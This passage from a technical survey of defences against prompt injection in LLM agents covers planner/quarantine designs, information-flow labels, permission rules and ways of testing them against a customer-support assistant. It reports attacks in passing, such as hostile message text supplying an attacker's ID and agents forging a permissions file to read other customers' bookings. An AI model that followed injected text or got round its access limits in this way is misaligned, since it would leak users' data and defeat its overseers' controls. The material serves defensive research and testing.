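If nothing may pass from the quarantined model to the planner, the pattern can complete only data-independent tasks, meaning those for which the planner can choose the tools without information from the data. It can send a summary of three emails, but it can't carry out the requests in them, because the choice of tools depends on what the requests are. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested this strict form on software bug repair. The planner could edit the code but could not see the bug report, and it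 completed none of the tasks.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds labels to the two-model pattern. As described in *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, the planner writes a complete program from the user's request, and an ordinary interpreter runs it. The interpreter attaches labels called capabilities to every value and checks them against policies, written as Python functions, before each tool call. Hostile text can change what a variable contains but not which calls the program makes.

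*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that a planner that writes the program in advance must know the format of each tool's output before seeing any, so developers have to add those formats to the tool descriptions. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job. A more serious restriction is that tool outputs cannot add new steps to the plan.

An attacker can also manipulate the arguments in a fixed plan. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, asked a CaMeL agent to give a homeowner's daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. The plan was correct, but hostile text in the message supplied the attacker's ID, and the attacker got access. A policy that accepted IDs only from trusted sources should have stopped this attack, but it would also have refused the genuine request, because the daughter's real ID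 came from the same message.

Costa and colleagues' FIDES system gives the planner more freedom. It hides a value in a variable only if reading the value would make the labels on the planner's prompt more restrictive. The planner can still open the variable, but the host then blocks any later action that requires a trusted prompt. Alternatively, the planner can have the quarantined model answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

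Suppose a user asks the agent to schedule a meeting if any of the last three emails requests one. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns "yes". The planner receives only that word, has the quarantined model store the date and names in a variable, and passes the variable to the calendar tool. A policy may allow this because a yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of untrusted influence.

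FIDES blocks many banking tasks in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, because the planner would have to act on untrusted free text. FIDES also does not hide what an action itself reveals. If the assistant emails only the customers whose records show a late payment, receiving the email discloses the late payment, even if the email is blank.

Labels don't correct poor judgement either. In one test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent classified a large payment as suspicious without reading the description, then changed the password. The policy allowed the change because the agent had read only trusted fields.

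### Planning before reading anything untrusted

CaMeL and FIDES treat tool descriptions as trusted. *ACE*, which Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, does not, because a malicious app can put instructions in its own description. ACE's planner receives only the user's request, not a list of installed apps, and writes a program using invented apps such as "file reader" and "email sender". A model then compares each invented app with each relevant installed app separately, so one app's description cannot make the model exclude a competitor.

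Before the program runs, ACE's checker traces how data would move through it. In one example, the program would load bank details and pass them to an email app cleared for personal but not financial data, so ACE rejects it before the agent reads any bank details.

The program may contain branches and loops, so it can handle values that were anticipated when it was written. However, ACE supports only single requests and standalone apps, and support for longer conversations is future work.

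### How many tasks the designs complete

| Design and test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict two-model pattern; software repair with GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| CaMeL; AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 30.9% | 41.5% | 0% |
| FIDES; AgentDojo with GPT-4o | 70–99%, depending on the kind of task | 41–59% | 152 | 0 |

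The first two rows come from Hu and colleagues, who saved computing costs by giving CaMeL three attempts to write its program instead of ten. CaMeL's own paper reported about 35% of tasks completed. For FIDES, AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found no real violation.

*The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) reports that 2.5% of newly written attacks succeeded against CaMeL and 17.5% against an undefended agent, while CaMeL completed 27.5% of the tasks. One filter let 7.5% of the attacks through but completed 90% of the tasks. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which would fit a set of 40 cases. If so, CaMeL allowed one attack and the filter three. That difference is too small to rank them on attacks blocked, but the gap in completed tasks is much clearer.

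ACE blocked all 1,054 attacks in one benchmark. It called the expected app in about 60% to 85% of cases, depending on the models, but that benchmark did not measure whether the answers were correct. In a different test that measured correctness, ACE with GPT-4o got 80% to 100% of the results right and took about 11 to 20 seconds per request.

Better models should reduce some of these losses. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, which was better at working with variables. Most of these tests used models now well behind the best. But a stronger model still cannot complete a task that requires an action the policy forbids.

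Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the comparison with an undefended agent is also somewhat unfair. The undefended agent in such tests acts without approval, whereas many real products ask the user to approve every consequential action. The researchers therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without any approval. With o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. The paper's own agent, Prudentia, which extends FIDES by showing the planner the labels and policies, finished 59.1%. Labels can therefore let an agent do more on its own in a company that already requires approvals.

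### Isolation and structured messages in OpenClaw

A simpler design lets the privileged model read a summary of the untrusted text. In March 2026, Cheng and Tsao tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*. A reader agent summarises incoming email and can only save the summary. An actor agent reads the summary, never the original email, and can send messages. They also tested a fixed format for the summary, with fields for the sender, subject, main points and requested actions.

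They started with 22,899 attacks from an earlier contest and kept the 649 that had beaten a single agent running GPT-5-mini. They then tried those 649 against each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 (100%, by selection) |
| Structured messages, one agent | 92 (14.18%) |
| Separate agents, free-text summary | 2 (0.31%) |
| Separate agents and structured messages | 0 |

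Using the same attacks throughout makes isolation and formatting easy to compare, and the gap between 2 successes and 92 is strong evidence that isolation matters more. The difference between 2 and 0 could easily be chance. With no successes in 649 attempts, the true success rate for attacks like these could still be almost 0.5%.

The selection makes the improvement over a single agent harder to judge. Models vary from run to run, so some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed on a second try even without defences, which may explain part of the fall from 100%. When Hu and colleagues reran 11 attacks that had succeeded against their own agent, five times each, all 55 attempts failed.

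The selection also leaves out 22,250 attacks that the single agent resisted. Cheng and Tsao scale the two-agent result to the full set and get 0.009%, which relies on the plausible but untested assumption that all of these attacks would also fail against two agents. They also did not write new attacks designed to survive the summary, although hostile content reached 63.7% of the summaries in the full design. The actor reads text derived from hostile email, so its prompt is untrusted under the label rules. The design makes attacks much less likely to succeed but does not guarantee that an attacker cannot influence the choice of action.

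### Rules about tools and rules about people

Labeling individual values requires changes throughout an agent's software. Ji and colleagues instead label whole tools, agents and document stores. Their system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies regardless of what the agent or its user prefers. It builds a graph of which component passed information to which, then checks for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path from a tool that reads highly sensitive personal data to the email tool. Another blocks any path from an unvetted document store to a tool rated above low sensitivity.

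SEAgent stopped every attack in two benchmarks. In a third, it wrongly flagged 5.13% of ordinary tasks that used three or more tools and none of the simpler ones. These tests used correct labels, which a language model proposed and people checked.

For the support assistant, such rules would be too coarse. A rule against emailing anything from the customer-records tool would stop customer 12's factory name from reaching customer 7, but it would also stop customer 7 from receiving its own order status. SEAgent also allows any call that no rule matches, so a harmful call can go through if someone forgot to write a rule against it. Progent blocks unmatched calls.

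Conflux, from November 2026, starts from people's existing permissions. In Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, an action may run only if everyone who influenced it has permission to perform it:

for every u in I(a), P(u, a) = permit,

where I(a) is the set of people whose text or choices influenced action a. This applies the privilege-dropping rule that David C passed on to several parties at once. If Ava asks an agent to update a record using a report by Ben, both need permission to update it. The system never has to decide whether Ben's report is hostile.

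Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that this prevents an action from exceeding anyone's permissions, provided the system records every influence correctly. The condition fails if a trusted employee copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system lists only the employee as the document's author.

The precision of the record also affects how many legitimate tasks are allowed. In 208 simulated tasks that the rule should have allowed, recording everyone who might have written the text led to 35 wrong refusals, while recording the actual authors led to none. The simulation involved no language model, and the AgentDojo runs used only actions that read data, so the evidence does not yet show how Conflux performs when an agent tries to change something.

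Conflux would suit the assistant's refund tool only with some redesign. Customer 7 has no permission to issue refunds, so if the model read the ticket before requesting a refund, Conflux would refuse the request even after an employee had approved it. The employee could instead enter the refund in a form that the ticket's text cannot influence. Conflux also does not solve the email problem, because its proof does not cover messages, which are left to separate rules on who may see what. SEAgent restricts emails but does not distinguish between customers. FIDES fits the support assistant's leak best, because it uses reader labels to check whether the actual recipient is among the people who may read that particular text.

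### When labels block too much

One objection to using labels is that they only ever become stricter. After a long conversation, almost everything is labelled untrusted and off-limits to anyone outside the company, so the assistant can do nothing useful. Costa and colleagues found good evidence for this. When they added labels and policy checks to an ordinary agent, without hiding any text from the planner, its success rate on Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20%.

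Hiding text in variables slows the spread, but some tasks still need an exception. For secrecy, this exception is called declassification, in which an authorized person allows more people to read a value. An employee might find a useful workaround in customer 12's ticket, confirm that the sentence describing it contains nothing private, and release that sentence to all customers. Kolluri and colleagues left blanket declassification out of Prudentia because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. Prudentia instead prompts the user to approve the particular call.

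They do include endorsement, the equivalent for trust. Suppose an email lists ten jobs. The user can read the email once and mark it as trusted, and the agent can then do all ten jobs without asking for approval each time. Any hostile line the user overlooked would also count as trusted, so endorsement works best for short texts.

Typed extraction avoids asking a person by limiting how much untrusted text can express. A yes-or-no answer cannot carry an instruction to email a stranger. The answer can still be false, and several answers together can convey more than one can, so the host should also limit how many extractions a session may make from the same source. Costa and colleagues left fixed formats out of their AgentDojo tests because most tasks didn't need them, so their results don't measure how well typed extraction works.

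Twin Agent, by Hu and colleagues, allows a wider channel between the two models. The model that reads untrusted text sends the privileged model a hint of at most 100 characters for its next step, and a detector screens each hint. Twin Agent completed 62.5% of the software repairs that the strict two-model pattern could not do at all, at about twice the cost of an undefended agent. An attack designed for it succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). The approach relies on short texts being too weak to take over a strong model, which has been observed in today's models but may not hold for future ones.

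Everything else still needs human approval. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Labels reduced this to 32, and FIDES to 19. Fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue, but Kolluri and colleagues assume that people reject every malicious request, and they did not test real reviewers.

The labels can make those reviews easier. When the host blocks the email to customer 7, it can show the employee the draft, its recipient and the source of each passage used to write it. The employee can then see that the factory's name came from customer 12's ticket, remove the name, and approve the rest.

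## Testing the limits and measuring the damage that remains

A company could test the support assistant's permissions by replacing the model with a script that requests every operation the limits should block. It could also write hostile tickets and count how many fool the model, but that count would change with the model.

Mellafe Zuvic did this on a small scale, using a fixed output in place of a compromised model. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker fully controls the agent. If a limit holds under that assumption, relying on it does not require evidence that the model is hard to fool.

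### A script in place of the model

The script runs in a copy of the system that uses the real host code and policies but has invented customers and a mock payment service. Each customer's documents contain a unique marker phrase, so the tester can tell whose documents a leaked chunk came from. The tester takes the forbidden requests from the inventory of operations and pairs them with similar requests that should succeed.

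| Plane | Requests that should fail | Requests that should succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | While handling customer 7's ticket, search for customer 12's marker; fetch customer 12's chunk by its number; write to the index | Search for customer 7's marker |
| Generation | Edit a template through the record-update tool; load a template with the wrong hash; display an image from an outside address | Load a signed template; display a link to a retrieved manual |
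| Tool | Call a hidden tool by name; refund €50.01, another customer's order or the same order twice; email a stranger | Refund €30 on the ticket's order after an employee approves it |

Without the last column, a system that refused everything would get a perfect security score. *AgentSecBench* (2026) pairs every attack with a harmless request for this reason. Such pairs also help confirm a fix. Tests in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that a low-trust agent could read another group's records because the code checked only the tenant. After the fix, all 36 forbidden reads failed and all 36 permitted ones succeeded.

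Next, the script combines steps into chains that cross planes:

- Read customer 12's fault report with an employee's approval, then email its marker to customer 7.
- Add a note to a ticket, wait for the nightly indexing job, and search for the note from another session.
- Copy a ticket's text into a scheduled job, then check whether the host presents it the next morning as the user's request.

Fifteen tools give 225 ordered pairs and 3,375 ordered triples, few enough for a script to try them all with a handful of arguments each.

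The tester should judge the results from server logs and the final state of the data, as Baig and colleagues did, not from what the agent reports. They also found a check in their own code that recorded the same verdict whatever happened, so it could never fail. To catch such mistakes, the tester can run each forbidden request once with its limit switched off. If the request still fails, the test isn't measuring the limit. Liu and colleagues describe an attack that rebuilt almost nothing from clinical notes even without a defence, so a low score with the defence would have proved very little.

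### Revoked access, stale permissions, shared caches and new tools

Some limits work on the day of the test but fail after something changes. To test for a revoked approval, the test script prepares an approved refund, pauses while an employee withdraws the approval, and then continues. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 fixed vulnerabilities in three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover the action the agent carried out. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script.

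Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check authority again when the change becomes permanent, which added less than a millisecond on average. The service has to check in one step that an approval is still live and that it applies to the current version. Suppose an employee approves a refund for version 7 of a ticket, the ticket changes, and someone gives and then withdraws an approval for version 8. The first approval is still live and version 8 is current. A service that checked these facts separately would pay the refund, although version 8 has no live approval.

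To check for stale permissions, the tester reassigns an employee and searches again a minute later under the same login. In another test, the tester deletes a ticket, restores last week's backup and searches for the ticket's marker. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) warns that backups can preserve revoked vectors, so the system has to keep a list of revocations and apply it during every restore.

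Memory needs its own test, because many memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five such systems an old policy and its replacement. None enforced the revocation in every case. Two returned both policies, one by default and the other after a settings change. These two systems ranked the old policy first, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

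A cache, which stores earlier results for reuse, can bypass a permission check that ran correctly the first time. If the assistant stores answers by question text alone, customer 12 could ask "What is the status of my last order?" and receive customer 7's answer if customer 7 has already asked the same question. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests planting a marker in each session and looking for it in the other sessions. A separate cache for each user prevents such leaks, but *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) notes that it leaves fewer answers to reuse, which raises cost and delay.

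Model providers also cache intermediate results from processing prompts. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three providers that keep these caches separate for each account. OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, sent its users' requests under its own credentials, so each provider treated them all as coming from one account. A user could then detect that someone else had recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. When users supplied their own provider credentials, the separation returned. Any company that sends all its customers' requests through one provider account should run the same test with two customers.

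To test how the system handles new tools, the tester adds a harmless sixteenth tool to a connected server, restarts the assistant and has the script call it. The call should fail until someone has reviewed the tool. Mellafe Zuvic's policy checker enforces this by blocking any tool its policy doesn't list.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised chunks per query | Forbidden chunks returned to the application, divided by searches |
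| Forbidden calls executed | Forbidden operations that took effect, divided by those requested |
| False denials | Permitted operations that the system blocked, divided by those requested |
| Approvals per task | Requests for human approval, divided by tasks |
| Added delay | Extra time per request with the limits on, for the median and the slowest 5% |
| Task completion | Share of ordinary tasks finished correctly |

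The script can supply the first three. Measuring approvals and task completion requires a real model working on ordinary tickets, and delay is worth measuring with both the script and the model.

It helps to count the total number of unauthorised chunks returned as well as the share of searches that leak, because a search that returns 50 such chunks is worse than one that returns one. If the system uses a post-filter, the tester should also count the unauthorised chunks that enter the prompt. The tester should count approval requests per task and per day, since even Progent's low approval rate could produce more requests than a busy team would read.

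Many evaluations report one attack success rate, which mixes several outcomes. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separated them using 128 scenarios and five small models. Each model read hostile text and made a request. The experiment then submitted that request unchanged under a broad credential and under three kinds of credential limited to the task.

Of the models' 2,054 requests outside their tasks, 1,649 ran with the broad credential and none ran with the limited credentials. The other 405 failed even with the broad credential, so their failure can't be attributed to the limits. With the broad credential, harmful actions followed 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions, depending on the model. An ordinary attack test would therefore have given the same permissions very different scores with different models.

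An attack success rate alone also doesn't show how much a defence limits the agent's ability to complete its tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context*, two filters let through the same share of new attacks, but the agent could complete 90% of its tasks with one and only 40% with the other. No attack from an older set succeeded against any configuration, including the agent with no defence.

Test results also depend on what counts as a leak. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed copied passages from a RAG system's answers. Long verbatim copying fell to zero, but an attacker who adapted three questions to the system's replies still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. Searching answers only for marker phrases would miss such leaks, which is a good reason to count forbidden chunks before the model can paraphrase them.

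### What zero leaks can prove

If a system leaks with probability p on each probe, the chance that n independent probes all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the leak rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean probes | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first two rows match the numbers of injection probes and cross-tenant probes that Arceo and Narsing ran against each gated configuration without a leak. Dividing 3 by the number of probes gives nearly the same bounds as the table. Even a 1% leak rate would mean ten leaks a day in a system that runs 1,000 searches a day.

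The formula assumes independent probes, but testers often reword a few ideas. Arceo and Narsing's 90 injection probes covered four kinds of attack. If all wordings of each kind succeeded or failed together, the 90 probes would count as only four, and the upper bound would be 53%. The effective number of probes is probably between four and 90. Varying the users, documents and permissions adds more information than another rewording, because the wording is not an input to the gate.

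An adaptive attacker causes a deeper problem because the bound describes the average over the kinds of probe that the tester chose, while the attacker looks for exceptions. If one request in 10,000 leaks, 300 random probes would miss the leak 97% of the time, but an attacker who finds that request can use it every time. Baig and colleagues write that passing n trials "bounds a rate and not a possibility". Adaptive tests are still rare. In Liu and colleagues' survey, only 11 of 118 studies let the attacker learn from replies across several queries.

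A structural argument covers requests that nobody has tried. For the support assistant's index, it has three parts:

1. The answering service can reach the index only through a database account without write permission.
2. The database checks that permission on every request.
3. Nothing the model can write or run changes the account or its permissions.

If all three are true, no wording can make the assistant write to the index, but tests are still needed to find out whether they are true. Baig and colleagues removed the customer argument from a tool so that an agent could not ask for another hotel's bookings. No tool call returned those bookings, but in 12 of 56 trials, agents with command-line access got them by forging the file that stored their permitted scope. The script should therefore try every file, command and network connection available to the agent, as well as its tools.

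*Agenra* (2026) describes a permission checker with computer-checked proofs, which blocks forbidden calls even if the agent makes them deliberately. Its guarantees still depend on the company writing the right policy and on tools doing only what they declare. If an attacker changes an address in the company directory, the checker can follow its rules perfectly and still approve an email to the attacker.

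### A benchmark that starts after the model has failed

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, September 2026) tested a whole chain of controls in this way. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate decides on it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the log. Each of the 313 test cases begins with the proposed action, so none depends on fooling a model. The cases are 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 disguised ones, 31 attacks on approvals and 32 faults such as a missing policy file.

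| Arrangement | Disguised actions that got through | Ordinary tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The first column covers the 117 disguised actions that could run. The sandbox, which lets the operating system restrict the files a program may change, stopped three quarters of the attacks that had passed the four roles. It also caused all the wrong refusals, which affected six of the 54 ordinary tasks. Jing traces them to the gate allowing work in a temporary folder that the sandbox did not let the agent change. Another check, which compared the approved file with the file about to run, did not change the results in the table but raised the share of approval attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

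The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the disguised actions for real, 66 gave a usable result, and five of those 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is a coincidence, because the simulation had not predicted any of these five. One deleted a file outside the permitted folder because the sandbox did not restrict deletions on a different drive.

Jing also gave three models 150 of the cases and told them to require approval for dangerous actions. The models let through 90% to 100% of the disguised cases. However, Jing counted every request for approval as granted, for both the models and the gate, so a careful human reviewer could lower both figures. The benchmark covers commands and files on one Windows computer, so it provides no evidence about retrieval.

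The tests exposed four bugs that design reviews had missed. One let an agent use the same approval twice, and the log looked normal until a test tried it. Another caused an error on every request of two kinds, which the system treated as a refusal, so the bug looked like stricter security. Pairing each request that should be refused with one that should succeed would catch this kind of bug.

### The support assistant after restriction

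For a refund ticket, the restricted assistant has four tools: search, order lookup, a capped refund and a reply to the ticket's author. We can now recalculate the worst case.

| What one hostile ticket can reach in a session | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks to read | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Index entries to change | All | None |
| Templates to change | 12 | None |
| Tools to call | 15 | 4 |
| Refunds | €100,000 | One of at most €50, after an employee approves it |
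| Email recipients | Anyone | The ticket's author |

The refund total falls by a factor of 2,000, and the number of readable chunks falls by a factor of 20. Even if an outsider supplied the hostile text, perhaps in a delivery note, the reply would still go to customer 7, who can already read most of those chunks.

The last column depends on correct code and settings, so the company should compare it with the most the script managed to read, change and send.

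### The harm that remains

Logs and revocation limit what gets past the permissions only if the logs are complete. In Jing's first version, the log lost about 10% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once and 31% when eight did. Locking the file during each write stopped the losses but made writing about 4.5 times slower. A test should send many requests at once and compare the number of log entries with the number of requests.

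False answers are difficult to detect because the assistant can give one without breaking any rule. Suppose it uses an old ticket to tell customers that they have 90 days to claim a refund. Once someone notices the error, staff can use a log of the chunks behind each answer to find everyone who received the claim and correct it. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* recommends revoking the narrowest set of content that the evidence supports. That set could be all content from a publisher with a stolen login, one suspicious batch of uploads, or a single document if the records show what else came from it. Related false text stays in place if the set is too narrow, but widening it too far removes good documents.

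Misuse within the limits can add up. A customer with 200 orders could claim €50 on each and collect €10,000 without any single refund breaking the rule. Hagverdiyev notes that limits on actions and resources do not prevent repeated legitimate payments. A log that groups refunds by customer would reveal the pattern, and the company could then send that customer's later claims to a specialist. A monthly limit of €200 per customer would cap the loss in advance, though some honest customers would have to wait for a manual refund.

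Faults in the policy code can silently undo a limit. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's checker accepted a refund amount of "NaN" ("not a number") because a simple test for amounts above the ceiling returned false. A suite of 48 attack tests exposed the fault. If the log keeps each call's arguments and the facts the rule used, the company can run the corrected rule over old calls and find every one it should have blocked. In the meantime, it can revoke the refund tool's credential, and any delegated tokens already issued will expire within minutes.

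Hasty approvals remain possible wherever a person makes the final decision. The log should record what the employee saw and how long they took. A manager can also insert a few improper test requests and count how many get approved. If each approval covers one exact action and works only once, a careless click pays only one refund. Holding each payment for an hour would give a colleague time to withdraw the approval, as long as the payment service checks that the approval is still valid before sending the money.
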